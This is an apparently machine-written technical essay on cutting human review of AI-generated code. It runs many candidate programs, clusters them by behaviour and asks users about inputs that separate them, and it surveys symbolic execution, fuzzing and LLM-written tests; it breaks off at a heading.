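# Choosing Distinguishing Inputs to Reduce Human Review of AI-Generated Code

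## The review problem and the basic procedure

A language model can write many versions of a program for a single request, and the versions often behave differently. Someone then has to find out which of them, if any, does what the user intended. One way is to read the code. Another is to run every version on the same inputs, pick an input on which the outputs differ, and ask the user what the program should return for it. The answer rules out every version that returned something else. After a few answers, the remaining versions all behave alike on the inputs tried, and the user reads only one of them.

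The procedure is older than language models that write useful code, but it has come back because reviewing code has become the slow step. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, observes that AI produces code faster than people can review it, and that its bugs are harder to spot than those in hand-written code because the code looks right. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains that he was at first sceptical of running several coding agents at once because the natural bottleneck is how fast one person can review the results, and keeping up with a single model was already tough.

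### Where the many programs come from

The simplest way to get different programs is to send a language model the same request several times. The model draws its output partly at random, so eight identical requests can produce eight different programs. Commercial tools now add variety by using several models. The code editor Cursor has a command, introduced in its *3.0 · Changelog*, that runs one task on several models in parallel, each in its own isolated copy of the project. According to Cursor, another agent then comments on the results, and the user picks the best. GitHub's *Pick your agent* describes a similar arrangement, in which a developer assigns Copilot, Claude and Codex to the same task and compares their solutions.

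Running the same prompt repeatedly on the same model may not produce enough variety. In the forum thread *Cursor 2.0.x*, a user asked why anyone would do this, since the results would presumably be similar. A reply said that models can take very different approaches to a challenging task. How much the results differ can depend on the task.

Developers also run agents in parallel on different jobs, which adds to the reviewer's work without providing anything to compare. In a study with 16 participants, Hosn (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, tested a dashboard for supervising such sessions. Participants completed tickets at a 63% higher rate in short coding tasks, but they did not feel significantly more in control of the agents. Parallel sessions are useful for the procedure described here only when several of them work on the same request.

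### Why running is cheaper than reading

Testing eight short programs on four inputs takes 32 runs, which a computer finishes in moments. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) reports that its method needs *n* + *m* calls to a model and *n* × *m* runs for *n* programs and *m* test inputs, all written by the model, and that the calls take up most of the time. Once the programs exist, comparing them therefore takes little time if they are self-contained functions. A change to a large application may need a database and a lengthy build before it can run.

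Running programs side by side also shows where their outputs differ, even if nobody knows the right output. Lahiri stresses that only the user can say which behaviour is right, and the comparison shows where that judgement would make a difference.

Reading code takes effort, and it is not always enough. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) found that inspecting an automatically built program did not give users enough confidence in it, even users who could program. One reason was that the programs were dense text-matching expressions that were hard to read. One Microsoft-certified expert said of such a program, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am." A language model's Python is usually much easier to follow. The other reason, which applies equally to Python, was that users were unsure what they wanted in corner cases they had not yet seen.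 If someone has never considered what should happen to a repeated value, even clear code will not tell them what they want.

### An example with eight candidates

Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers, which sounds complete but is ambiguous. For the list [1,2,3,2,4], a person might want to keep one copy of each value, giving [1,2,3,4], or remove every value that repeats, giving [1,3,4]. If order matters, there are more readings, because a program that keeps one copy of each value could keep the first copy or the last, or sort the result.

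Suppose a model writes eight programs for this request. Each program is a *candidate*, and the eight together are the *pool*. Three keep the first occurrence of each value (behaviour A), for example with `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` in Python. Two keep the last occurrence (B). Two drop every value that appears more than once (C), for example with `[x for x in xs if xs.count(x) == 1]`. One returns the unique values in sorted order (D), with `sorted(set(xs))`. Their outputs on four short lists are as follows.

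| Behaviour | Candidates | [1,2,3] | [1,1,2] | [2,1,2] | [3,1,3,2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep first occurrences | 3 | [1,2,3] | [1,2] | [2,1] | [3,1,2] |
| B: keep last occurrences | 2 | [1,2,3] | [1,2] | [1,2] | [1,3,2] |
| C: drop every repeated value | 2 | [1,2,3] | [2] | [1] | [1,2] |
| D: sorted unique values | 1 | [1,2,3] | [1,2] | [1,2] | [1,2,3] |

An *intended program* is one that behaves as the person wants, and the pool may or may not contain one. The *expected output* on an input is whatever an intended program returns there. A *distinguishing input* is one on which at least two candidates give different outputs. The list [1,2,3] is not distinguishing, because it has no repeats and all eight candidates return it unchanged. The other three lists are distinguishing, but some separate more behaviours than others. On [1,1,2], only C's output differs from the rest. On [2,1,2],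 B and D give the same output, because keeping the last copies happens to leave the values in order. Only [3,1,3,2] separates all four behaviours. Lahiri's list, [1,2,3,2,4], would not separate A from D.

A *cluster* is a group of candidates that give the same outputs on every input tried so far. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) defines this precisely using execution signatures. A program's signature on a fixed series of inputs x₁, …, x_N is the series of its outcomes o₁, …, o_N, and two programs are in the same cluster exactly when their signatures are identical. A crash also counts as an outcome, labelled by its type of error. DiffCodeGen, the tool presented in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026), likewise runs all candidates on the same inputs and records errors and exit codes along with the outputs. In the example,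 the eight candidates form one cluster after [1,2,3]. Adding [1,1,2] splits them into clusters of six and two, adding [2,1,2] gives clusters of three, three and two, and after [3,1,3,2] the clusters match the four rows of the table.

No step so far has involved a person. The next step is to ask a *question* about what the program should do on some input, and whoever answers it is the *answerer*. In Le and colleagues' version, the question lists the candidates' outputs: should [3,1,3,2] give [3,1,2], [1,3,2], [1,2] or [1,2,3]? Suppose the list is a browsing history in which only the latest visit to each page counts. The person picks [1,3,2], and the procedure discards A, C and D, even though A's behaviour was the most common in the pool. It can discard whole clusters at a time because every member of a cluster gave the same output.

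The *version space* is the set of candidates consistent with every answer given so far. Lau, Domingos and Weld, in *Version Space Algebra and its Application to Programming by Demonstration*, extended this machine learning concept from yes-or-no classification to functions with any kind of output. In their definition, if H is a set of possible functions and D a series of examples, each an input *i* with its output *o*, the version space contains every function *h* in H for which *h(i) = o* on all of D. The simplest way to update it is to check each function against the new example and discard those that fail, which is enough for a pool of eight. Running another input takes some computer time and can split the clusters, but the version space shrinks only when somebody answers.

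Here one answer was enough because the question separated all four behaviours. If the first question had been about [2,1,2], the answer [1,2] would have left B and D, three candidates in all, and the person would have had to answer a second question. The questions continue, with candidates discarded after each answer, until the remaining candidates agree on every input tried. The person then reviews a *representative*, the one candidate shown for its cluster.

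The last review is still needed, partly because outputs on short lists don't show how fast a program runs. The one-line program for C above scans the whole list again for each element, which would be very slow on a list of a million. The person's answer may also match no candidate. Someone who only wanted to collapse *neighbouring* repeats would expect [3,1,3,2] to come back unchanged, but none of the eight programs does that. The version space is then empty, so the person knows to ask the model again. If the only question had been about [1,1,2], this person would have answered [1,2], and six wrong candidates would have survived with no sign of a problem.

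### Measuring success

Researchers usually evaluate methods of this kind on public collections of programming tasks that come with tests. HumanEval consists of short Python functions to complete from a description. MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) is a larger set of entry-level exercises. LiveCodeBench draws on programming contests and keeps adding new problems, which are less likely to have appeared in the models' training data. SWE-bench uses real issues from open-source projects on GitHub, which are solved by changing the project's existing code.

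The usual score is *pass@1*, the share of tasks on which the single program returned is correct, which in practice means that it passes the collection's tests. Pass@*k* counts a task as solved if any of *k* programs passes. The gap between the two is the most that a selection method can gain. If a model's first program is correct on 60 tasks out of 100, and its pool of eight contains a correct one on 80, then perfect questions with perfect answers could raise pass@1 from 60% to 80%, but any further gain would require new candidates.

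### Origins in programming by example

The idea developed in programming by example, where a user supplies a few inputs with their outputs and a synthesizer searches a small special-purpose language for programs that fit. Usually many do. The synthesizer in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) generated two fitting programs and an input on which they differed. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) credits Jha and colleagues with proposing distinguishing inputs for this purpose. Gulwani brought a version of the idea to Microsoft Excel in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (2011), the work behind the Flash Fill feature. The prototype ran all the fitting programs on every row of the spreadsheet and highlighted each cell for which they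 produced different results. The user could choose another result or type a new one, and no scenario in a suite of more than 100 problems took more than four rounds. Mayer and colleagues' 2015 paper turned the highlighting into direct questions, and participants in its user study made fewer errors without taking longer. Lahiri and others later applied the approach to language models in a system named TiCoder. More recently, Socrates, the system in *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), has users choose among general descriptions of behaviour instead of outputs on particular inputs.

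The spreadsheet tools had two advantages. First, Gulwani points out that it was enough to narrow the choice to programs that agree on the rows in the spreadsheet, whereas a function in a piece of software will receive inputs that nobody has listed. Second, the tools searched a very large set of programs. A synthesizer of this kind can store as many as 10⁵⁰ programs in a compact form, and for Flash Fill, Le and colleagues sampled 2,000 of them to cluster and build questions from. If the language could express the intended program, the set was almost sure to contain it; Gulwani had found no expressible problem on which the tool failed to reach the right solution. There is no such assurance that eight samples from a language model will include the intended program, even though Python can express nearly anything.

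### The argument for asking instead of reading

The case for using this procedure on AI-generated code rests on five premises.

1. *Clusters reflect real differences in behaviour.* Candidates in different clusters must differ in some way the person cares about, and candidates in the same cluster must go on agreeing on inputs nobody has tried.
2. *Some method can find inputs that separate the candidates.* For lists of integers, a few short lists with repeats will do. Two versions of a tax calculation might differ only for a taxpayer who moved abroad in a leap year.
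3. *Few questions suffice.* Four behaviours took one question in the example. With less fortunate inputs, each of which sets a single behaviour apart from the rest, they could take three.
4. *The answers are correct and cheap.* A person who hastily picks [1,2,3] above loses both B candidates for good, because the basic procedure never takes a candidate back. Working out the expected output must also be less trouble than reading the code.
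5. *The pool contains the intended program.* Had all eight candidates kept first occurrences, no input would have separated them, and the person with the browsing history would never have faced a question.

If all five hold, a person does less work and has at least as much assurance that the program is right. The amount of work saved depends on what the procedure is compared with. Almost any scheme of questions looks good compared with reading eight programs, but a developer who had asked the model for one program would have had only one to read.

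## When two programs count as behaving the same

The procedure keeps or discards whole clusters, so it can be no more reliable than its test for whether two programs behave alike. Researchers use four standards, and a pair of programs can meet one and fail another.

*Identical text* is the easiest test to apply. Two copies of the same code do the same thing if they start from the same state and use no randomness. But many programs that behave identically fail this test, such as two that differ only in the name of one variable.

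Ideally, a reviewer would know whether two programs f and g are *equal on all inputs*, meaning f(x) = g(x) for every input x. *EquiBench* (2025), a collection of 2,400 program pairs for testing how well language models reason about code, defines equivalence this way.

*Disagreement below a stated rate* allows rare exceptions. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use a probability distribution that represents the inputs the program will receive in use. A program's error is the probability that its output differs from the intended program's on an input drawn from this distribution. The program counts as equivalent if its error is at most ε, for example 1%.

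The clusters in the example are based on *equality on a finite set* of inputs. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) explicitly uses this standard as a substitute for equality on all inputs, which no method can check in general.

One of the three candidates with behaviour A used `dict.fromkeys`. Suppose the other two look like this:

```python
def with_set(xs):
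    seen, out = set(), []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in seen:
            seen.add(x)
            out.append(x)
    return out

def with_list(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in out:
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

The three programs in the cluster return the same result for any list of numbers. On `[[1],[1]]`, a list that contains two lists, `with_list` returns 1, while `with_set` and the `dict.fromkeys` version stop with an error because Python doesn't allow a list as a set element or dictionary key. The request was about integers, so the difference arguably doesn't matter. If the request had only mentioned "a list", the two programs that fail would have a bug that no list of numbers could reveal.

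### What agreement on random inputs is worth

Suppose two programs give different outputs on a fraction e of inputs. They give the same output on a random input with probability 1 − e, so they agree on every one of N independent random inputs with probability (1 − e)^N.

| Share of inputs on which the programs differ | N = 100 | N = 300 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
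| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.9% | 99% |

If two programs differ on a fraction e of inputs, the number of random inputs tested, N, must be at least log δ / log(1 − e) to keep the chance of missing the difference at or below δ. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) proves this for trials that each compare two newly sampled programs on a random input. For a 5% chance of a miss, N is roughly 3/e. That is 299 inputs if the programs differ on 1% of inputs, and about three million if they differ on one in a million.

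A pool needs somewhat more inputs than a single pair, because each extra program is another chance for a wrong one to match the intended program on every input tested. Chan and Cotterell give a bound that covers all the programs at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program f that agrees with the intended one on N random inputs has an error of at most (ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ))/N, where p(f) is the probability assigned to f beforehand. For eight equally likely programs, about 510 inputs bring the error bound down to 1% with 95% confidence. A computer can run all of them, and the person only has to answer the few that become questions. However, Chan and Cotterell note that a larger set of inputs divides the programs into finer classes, which can mean more questions.

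These formulas hold only for inputs drawn independently from the distribution that matters. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. The program sorted them but then put them in a set, which does not preserve order. HumanEval's tests missed the mistake. When the common elements were numbers such as 2, 3 and 4, the output was still sorted, because the standard version of Python happens to list a set of whole numbers from 0 to 7 in ascending order. The lists [6,8,1] and [6,8,1] exposed the mistake. Ten thousand random lists of digits from 0 to 7 would not have exposed it, since e is zero for those inputs.

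Liu and colleagues responded by building HumanEval+, which raised the average number of tests per task from under 10 to 764. Measured pass rates across 26 models fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many programs each model was allowed. Adding more inputs has diminishing returns, though. Valentin and colleagues generated ten programs per task with GPT-4o and flagged the tasks where the programs disagreed. Going from 100 to 10,000 inputs raised the share of tasks with errors that were flagged from 68% to 74% on MBPP and from 66% to 72% on HumanEval. All ten programs probably shared some of the remaining errors, which more inputs would not have revealed.

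Testing two programs on any practical number of inputs therefore cannot rule out a difference on a rare input. The difference may be accidental, such as a mishandled leap day, or deliberate. Someone hiding a back door could make a program misbehave only when its input is one particular 64-bit number. A tester drawing 64-bit numbers at random would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ of them for a 95% chance of hitting it.

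A cluster can mix correct and incorrect programs. If its representative is incorrect, the person may accept it, or may notice the fault and reject the whole cluster, including its correct programs. This can happen even if the person answers every question correctly, because no question separated the cluster's members.

Tests written by professionals also leave such mixtures. Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, examined 331 AI-written patches for SWE-bench issues that had passed the projects' tests. Running the code confirmed that 94 of them, or 28%, behaved differently from the reference patch on some input. Some of these may still be correct, because a patch may add harmless behaviour, but the tests alone would have put all 94 in the same cluster as the reference. They also challenged 230 of the labels on 1,200 EquiBench pairs, and running the programs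 showed that 216 of the 230 were mistaken. In one of their examples, two programs check a list before computing an answer, but one checks only how often each value occurs, while the other checks the values themselves. Given the list [0,0,2,2], the first returns 4 and the second returns 0.

### What a proof or a bounded check can add

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same on all inputs. For any program A and input n, consider a program P that immediately returns 0 and a program Q that runs A on n and then returns 0. P and Q behave the same exactly when A stops on n. An algorithm that could always decide equality could therefore decide whether any given program stops on a given input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025) uses an argument of this kind. Rice's theorem, from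 the early 1950s, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do.

If a time limit ends every run and there are finitely many valid inputs, a computer could in principle try them all. In practice, there may be too many. One programming task used in research allows lists of 1 to 13 whole numbers between −9 and 9, which makes about 4 × 10¹⁶ possible lists. Running them all at a million a second would take about 1,400 years.

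The theorem also allows proofs about particular pairs of programs. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) describes a tool that translates a program and its reorganised version into the language of the proof checker Coq, which verifies that both give the same results on all inputs. Language models can attempt such proofs too, as in *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026), which uses Haskell programs.

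A less demanding option is *symbolic execution*, which runs a program on placeholders instead of actual values. At each branch, the tool records the condition an input must meet to go that way. A constraint solver then searches for an input that meets the conditions and makes two programs behave differently. CrossHair's *The Details*, the manual page of one such tool for Python, gives the example of a function that accepts "y" and "yes" and a newer version that also accepts "Y" and "YES". Random strings would hardly ever include "YES", but the solver can get it from the condition in the code. It could find a back door's secret number the same way if the code compared the input directly with that number, but probably not if the code compared a cryptographic hash of the input.

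If the solver finds a difference, running both programs on that input easily confirms it. If it finds none, the meaning of that result depends on how much the search covered. *SpotIt* (2025) checks database queries against all possible tables of up to K rows, so it is guaranteed to find any counterexample within that limit but can miss one that needs K + 1 rows. The tool built by Ramos and Engler compares two C routines on a finite number of execution paths and verifies that they match on those paths, so if one routine is correct on a path, the other must be too. A search that runs out of time establishes nothing about the paths it did not reach, and CrossHair's manual warns that finding no difference does not guarantee equivalence.

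Such checks can also compare more than two programs at once. In one set of test cases in *Bound to be Complete* (2026), the solver encodes 100 database queries in a single formula and finds one database that sorts them into classes.

### Deciding what counts as a difference

All of this assumes that "the same output" has a clear meaning. Kachroo and colleagues make every comparison relative to four choices: which inputs are valid, which effects of the program count, what to assume about files and outside services, and how long a program may run. They require fixing these choices beforehand, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing a disagreement.

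How to compare errors is one such choice. CrossHair can treat all exceptions as equal, compare only their types, or compare their messages as well. If messages count, two programs that reject the same bad input with different messages end up in different clusters. Chan and Cotterell use a single error output for every exception and time-out, so a crash and an endless loop count as the same behavior.

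Time limits can separate programs that compute the same function. For a list of a million different numbers, `with_list` makes about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons, which would take well over an hour, while `with_set` finishes in about a second, so the two would differ under the 60-second limit that Valentin and colleagues use. *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (2024) allows each program four times as long as the reference solution took, with a minimum of one second, but this rule can't be applied to a new request, which has no reference solution. It also helps to record why a program failed. Usami, Hara and colleagues point out in *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026) that the HumanEval+ checker they used records a time-out on a single input as an ordinary failure.

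Exact comparison is too strict for floating-point arithmetic, where 0.1 + 0.2 does not exactly equal 0.3. *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* accepts decimal results that differ by up to 10⁻⁶. This works when comparing one program with a reference, but when programs are grouped into clusters, the grouping can depend on the order of the comparisons. If three programs return 0, 0.0000008 and 0.0000016, the second result matches the first and third, but those two do not match each other.

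Sometimes several outputs are acceptable. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) mentions a library search function that may return the position of any matching element when there are duplicates. For database queries, *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) lists repeated rows, missing values and row order among the things that affect results. A common test of query results, as *SpotIt* defines it, checks only whether every row in one result also appears in the other, which ignores order and repetition. The choice of rule can change the clusters. If the person removing duplicates did not care about order, a comparison could sort the outputs first. This would merge behaviours A, B and D, leaving two clusters, of sizes six and two, instead of four.

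A program that uses randomness can give different results on the same input. *DS-1000* (2022), a benchmark of data science problems, includes tasks such as drawing 100 samples from a distribution, where two runs of the reference solution give different results. Fixing the random seed makes each program repeatable, but two correct programs that draw their random numbers in a different order will still differ. CrossHair accepts only deterministic code, and *DiffTestGen* (2026), a tool that generates tests to expose the effects of code changes, filters out tests with unstable results.

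Programs can also have effects that their return values don't show. CrossHair's manual compares two functions that delete the element at position i from a list and return nothing. With the list [9,0] and i = −1, one leaves the list unchanged and the other turns it into [9,9,0]. Comparing only return values would miss this difference. Similarly, a candidate that removed duplicates from the user's own list would look identical to one that returned a new list, unless the comparison also examined the original list afterwards. For programs that write to files or databases, each candidate needs its own copy of the same starting state, and the comparison has to include what each candidate changed.

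Invalid inputs can create differences that don't matter. If a task promises a positive number, two correct programs may handle −1 differently. Liu and colleagues added explicit conditions such as `assert n > 0` to the tasks and discarded inputs that violated them. *DIFUZZI* (2026) has a language model write a generator that turns random bytes into valid inputs, and checks what the generator produces before using it. Both methods had a reference program to work from. For a new request, somebody has to decide which inputs are valid, which was not obvious for [[1],[1]].

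### Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning

*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies bounded checking to pools of generated programs. It builds on *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025), which compared every pair of valid programs symbolically up to a fixed depth and used the resulting clusters to decide when a model should decline to answer. Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning (SEP) instead returns a program, without human input.

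1. A model generates N candidates, and SEP runs them on any examples in the task description. It discards candidates that crash or give a wrong output.
2. If the description has a block of input constraints, SEP extracts them and passes them to the solver as assumptions. Adding them to the programs as `assert` statements would create extra failure branches for the solver to explore.
3. SEP takes the remaining candidates one at a time and compares each with the representatives of the existing clusters, largest cluster first. CrossHair searches for a valid input on which the two differ in return value, exception or changes to their arguments. It has 15 seconds per condition and about 3.9 seconds per path.
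4. If CrossHair finds no difference in that time, the candidate joins the cluster. If it differs from every representative, it starts a new cluster.
5. SEP returns the representative of the largest cluster, on the assumption that correct programs tend to agree.

For example, in the task with 4 × 10¹⁶ possible lists, the program must return the largest product of any non-empty group of numbers in the list. All ten candidates passed the public examples, but CrossHair found that on [0,0,−1] one returned 0, which is correct, and another returned 1. SEP grouped the candidates into four clusters. The largest contained seven candidates, all of which passed the benchmark's tests.

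Cho and colleagues tested SEP with seven open models of 4 to 20 billion parameters on 164 tasks from HumanEval+ and 438 from LiveCodeBench. With ten candidates per task, SEP raised the average share of tasks solved from 75.4% for a single program to 82.6% on HumanEval+, and from 56.5% to 64.7% on LiveCodeBench. A perfect selector would have reached about 87% and 70%, so SEP achieved roughly three-fifths of the possible improvement. It beat or tied the other selection methods in 40 of 42 settings.

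The symbolic part accounts for only some of the gain. Removing the filter in step 1 lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on HumanEval+ and 4.0 on LiveCodeBench, about half of the total gain or more. The input constraints had almost no effect on the accuracy of the programs SEP returned, which was 64.7% with them and 64.6% without. They did improve the clusters, raising the share of pairs that SEP judged correctly on LiveCodeBench from 72% to 87%. This would matter more if a person were answering questions, because each false split could lead to a question about an input that can never occur.

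The main weakness is in step 4, where SEP treats two programs as behaving the same if it finds no difference before time runs out. Cho and colleagues looked at 8,969 runs in which the pool contained at least two correct programs. In 505 of them (5.6%), the largest cluster was mostly wrong, or it contained a correct program but had an incorrect representative. The second problem occurred in 303 runs, so at least that many had clusters that mixed correct and incorrect programs. This count leaves out clusters with a correct representative and a few incorrect members. The order of the candidates can also affect the result, because SEP compares each new candidate only with the cluster representatives.

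SEP also works only on Python functions with declared input types. Of 1,055 LiveCodeBench tasks, Cho and colleagues excluded 611 that read raw text input and six with faulty tests, leaving 438. With ten candidates, the symbolic analysis took about 75 seconds per LiveCodeBench task. CrossHair's manual advises using the tool on the smallest possible piece of logic and says it probably won't detect differences in complex code, so these results provide little evidence about changes that span a large application.

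## Finding inputs that separate candidates

Finding an input that separates two programs can be hard, but checking one is easy: run both programs on it and compare the outputs. Nobody needs to know the correct output, and the source of the input doesn't matter. So a solver, a fuzzer or a language model can propose many useless inputs, and the only loss is the time spent producing and running them.

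### Solving for a difference

The most direct way to separate two programs P and Q is to have a constraint solver search for an input x where P(x) ≠ Q(x). In the example, behaviour B keeps last occurrences and behaviour D returns sorted unique values. For a list [a, b] of two different numbers, B returns [a, b] and D puts the smaller number first, so the outputs differ exactly when a > b. A solver could return [1, 0]. Three of the four lists in the table failed to separate B from D, although a two-element list with no repeats can do so.

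Jha and colleagues built their 2010 synthesizer around this kind of search. It has to connect components from a library, such as "add 1" and "bitwise and", into a program without loops. Samanta explains in the lecture slides *Constraint-based Search, Part II* that the solver has to find which line each component goes on and which earlier line or program input supplies each of its arguments. The constraints ensure that every line holds exactly one component and that the program computes each value before using it. The synthesizer then works in a loop.

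1. The user gives one input with its correct output.
2. The solver finds a program that fits every example so far. If there is none, the synthesizer reports failure.
3. The solver looks for a second program that also fits, and an input x on which the two programs differ.
4. If it finds them, the user supplies the correct output for x, and the loop returns to step 2 with one more example.
5. If no such program and input exist, all the programs that fit behave alike, and the synthesizer returns one of them.

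*Synthesis From Examples* (Gulwani, 2012) illustrates the loop with a program that should turn off the rightmost run of 1s in a binary number. The user first gives the example 01011, which should become 01000. Two programs that fit are `(x+1) & (x-1)` and `(x+1) & x`, where `&` keeps a 1 only in positions where both numbers have one. On 00000, the first returns 00001 and the second returns 00000. The user answers 00000, which rules out the first. The second fits the next two answers but fails on 00110, which it leaves unchanged when the answer should be 00000. After six questions, all remaining candidates behave like `(((x-1) | x) + 1) & x`. Together with the first example, the six answers determine the output for all 32 five-bit inputs, provided that the components can express the intended program. If they can't, the remaining program may be wrong, so Samanta's diagram of the loop ends with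 a separate validation step.

With a pool of candidates, the programs already exist and the solver only has to find x, but it needs each program as a logical formula. Jha and colleagues' programs were short sequences of operations with exact definitions, while a candidate in Python may loop over a list of any length, call a library or read a file. Symbolic execution, the technique behind CrossHair, builds the formula one path at a time, and the number of paths can grow very quickly. In `with_list`, every element after the first is either new or a repeat, so a list of n elements allows 2ⁿ⁻¹ paths, which is 8 for four elements and more than a million for 21. Restricting the search to short lists keeps it manageable but misses any difference that appears only on long ones.

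### Generating and mutating inputs

Random generation requires only the ability to run the programs, but its success depends heavily on the range of values. Behaviours A, B and C can differ only when the list contains a repeated value. Four random whole numbers between minus one million and one million contain a repeat only about three times in a million, while four drawn from 0 to 4 contain one 81% of the time.

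Type-aware mutation, which Liu and colleagues used to build HumanEval+, makes small changes to valid inputs while preserving their type. It can raise or lower a number by one, or remove, copy or change an element of a list. For example, adding a copy of the first element to the end of [1,2,3] gives [1,2,3,1], for which B returns [2,3,1], C returns [2,3], and A and D return [1,2,3]. The method depends on its starting inputs, because small changes to a short list of small numbers rarely lead to a very different input.

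*Coverage-guided fuzzing* also mutates inputs, but it records which parts of the program each input executes and saves the inputs that reach new code to mutate further. It can therefore reach nested branches that purely random inputs would miss. DiffCodeGen, the tool in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, fuzzes one candidate and then runs every candidate in the pool on the saved inputs. The fuzzer can feed bytes directly to a complete program that reads text, but a function needs a *fuzz driver*, a small program that turns the bytes into arguments of the right type.

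Because the fuzzer measures the coverage of only one candidate, its results can depend heavily on which candidate it gets. If it gets `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`, any list executes the function's only line, so coverage provides no reason to prefer lists with repeats. `with_set` has an explicit branch for repeated values, so the first list with a repeat would add coverage. Fuzzing several candidates would reduce this dependence but take longer.

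### Inputs written by a language model

A language model can write inputs from the request alone, before any candidate exists. For the list example, it would probably suggest an empty list, negative numbers, and repeats that are next to each other or far apart. But the request doesn't show which of these cases the candidates will treat differently.

Another option is to let the model read a candidate first. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write tests that a known correct solution passes and a particular wrong program fails. At first, small models almost never produce such a test, so there is almost nothing to reward. Xu and colleagues therefore start by rewarding any test whose expected output is correct, and move on to the full goal once about 75% of the tests meet this standard.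 The wrong expected outputs in the remaining tests are a serious flaw in a test but not in a distinguishing input, because the answerer supplies the output.

*Mokav* (Etemadi, Su and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that gives the model both programs. The tool, also called Mokav, needs an example input on which the two programs give the same output. It runs both programs on this example and records the values of the variables they share. The prompt contains the code of both programs, a short description of each written by the model, the example with its output, and any values that a shared variable takes in only one program. The model then writes ten inputs, and Mokav runs both programs on them. If the outputs differ on any input, Mokav stops. Otherwise it adds the results for the first of the ten inputs to the prompt and requests ten more, for up to ten rounds.

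In one case, both programs read four numbers, sort them, and decide whether the first three or the last three could be the sides of a triangle. Both print TRIANGLE for 4 2 1 3. The model proposed 5 2 1 3, whose numbers can only form a straight line. For that input, one program printed SEGMENT and the other printed SIGMENT.

Etemadi and colleagues tested Mokav on 1,535 pairs of Python programs from the contest site Codeforces. Each pair was a user's last wrong attempt at a problem and their first accepted one, so a distinguishing input was certain to exist. With GPT-3.5, Mokav found one for 58.9% of the pairs in the first round and for 81.7% within ten rounds. With GPT-4o, it succeeded on 85.5%. Pynguin, a conventional test generator, succeeded on 4.9%, even with ten runs of up to 1,000 seconds for each pair.

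Mokav's most distinctive feature, feedback from running the programs, contributed fairly little. Without it, Mokav still succeeded on 79.4% of pairs with GPT-3.5, so most of the improvement after the first round probably came from more attempts. The example input mattered much more. Removing it, along with the execution data that depends on it, reduced the success rate to 26.3%, largely because the model could no longer infer what kind of input the programs accept. An example is easy to provide for two candidates in the same cluster, since any valid input already tried will do.

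Longer programs were harder to separate. Mokav succeeded on 96% of the shortest tenth of the pairs but only 72% of the longest tenth. Every version of the tool failed on the same 178 pairs, most of which required exact arithmetic. In one of these, the first program computes `int(n / k)` and the second computes `n // k`. For positive numbers, both divide and round down, but the first uses an intermediate floating-point number, which has limited precision. With k = 1, they agree on every positive n until 9,007,199,254,740,993, where the first result is too low by one. A random search over small numbers would never find this input. A programmer who knows the limits of floating-point numbers could write such an input immediately, and current models, which are far stronger than GPT-4o, probably could too.

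*BACE* (2026) adapts Mokav's approach. The model reads two candidates and the tests that both pass, then writes a script that generates random inputs likely to separate the candidates, so it doesn't have to find the exact input. S*, a method for selecting among programs, also uses a model to write inputs that separate a given pair.

In *BACE*, the model looks for separating inputs only among candidates that behave alike on all the existing tests. A similar order makes sense for any pool, starting with random and mutated inputs, because they take little compute to generate and one input can separate many candidates at once. The model and the solver then work only on candidates that still share a cluster. Eight candidates form 28 pairs, but a cluster of three needs only two searches, one comparing each of the other two members with the representative. Each search needs a time limit, because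 the two programs may be equivalent.

### Aiming at a difference instead of coverage

Most test generators try to execute as much of a program's code as possible, rather than to separate two programs. On [1,1,2], `with_list` runs every line and takes both branches, so a coverage tool would report 100% and could stop there. But A and B both return [1,2] on this list, so it does not separate them.

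Coverage helps tests reach the part of a large project where two versions differ. *DiffTestGen* measures the share of changed lines that a set of tests executes, counting both the old and the new version. The changed code is often in an internal function that tests shouldn't call directly, so the tool traces calls back to public functions and gives the model up to five of the shortest routes. In the Python library marshmallow, for example, a test can reach the internal function `_run_validator` by calling `validate`. After each round, the tool shows the model which changed lines the tests have not yet reached, and the process continues until the tests cover them all or coverage stops improving.

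On 463 pull requests (proposed changes to a project), the tests reached 90.7% of the changed lines on average and exposed a difference in 78.2% of the requests. A test can reach a changed line without exposing a difference, because some changes have no visible effect and others have one only for particular values.

### PatchDiff

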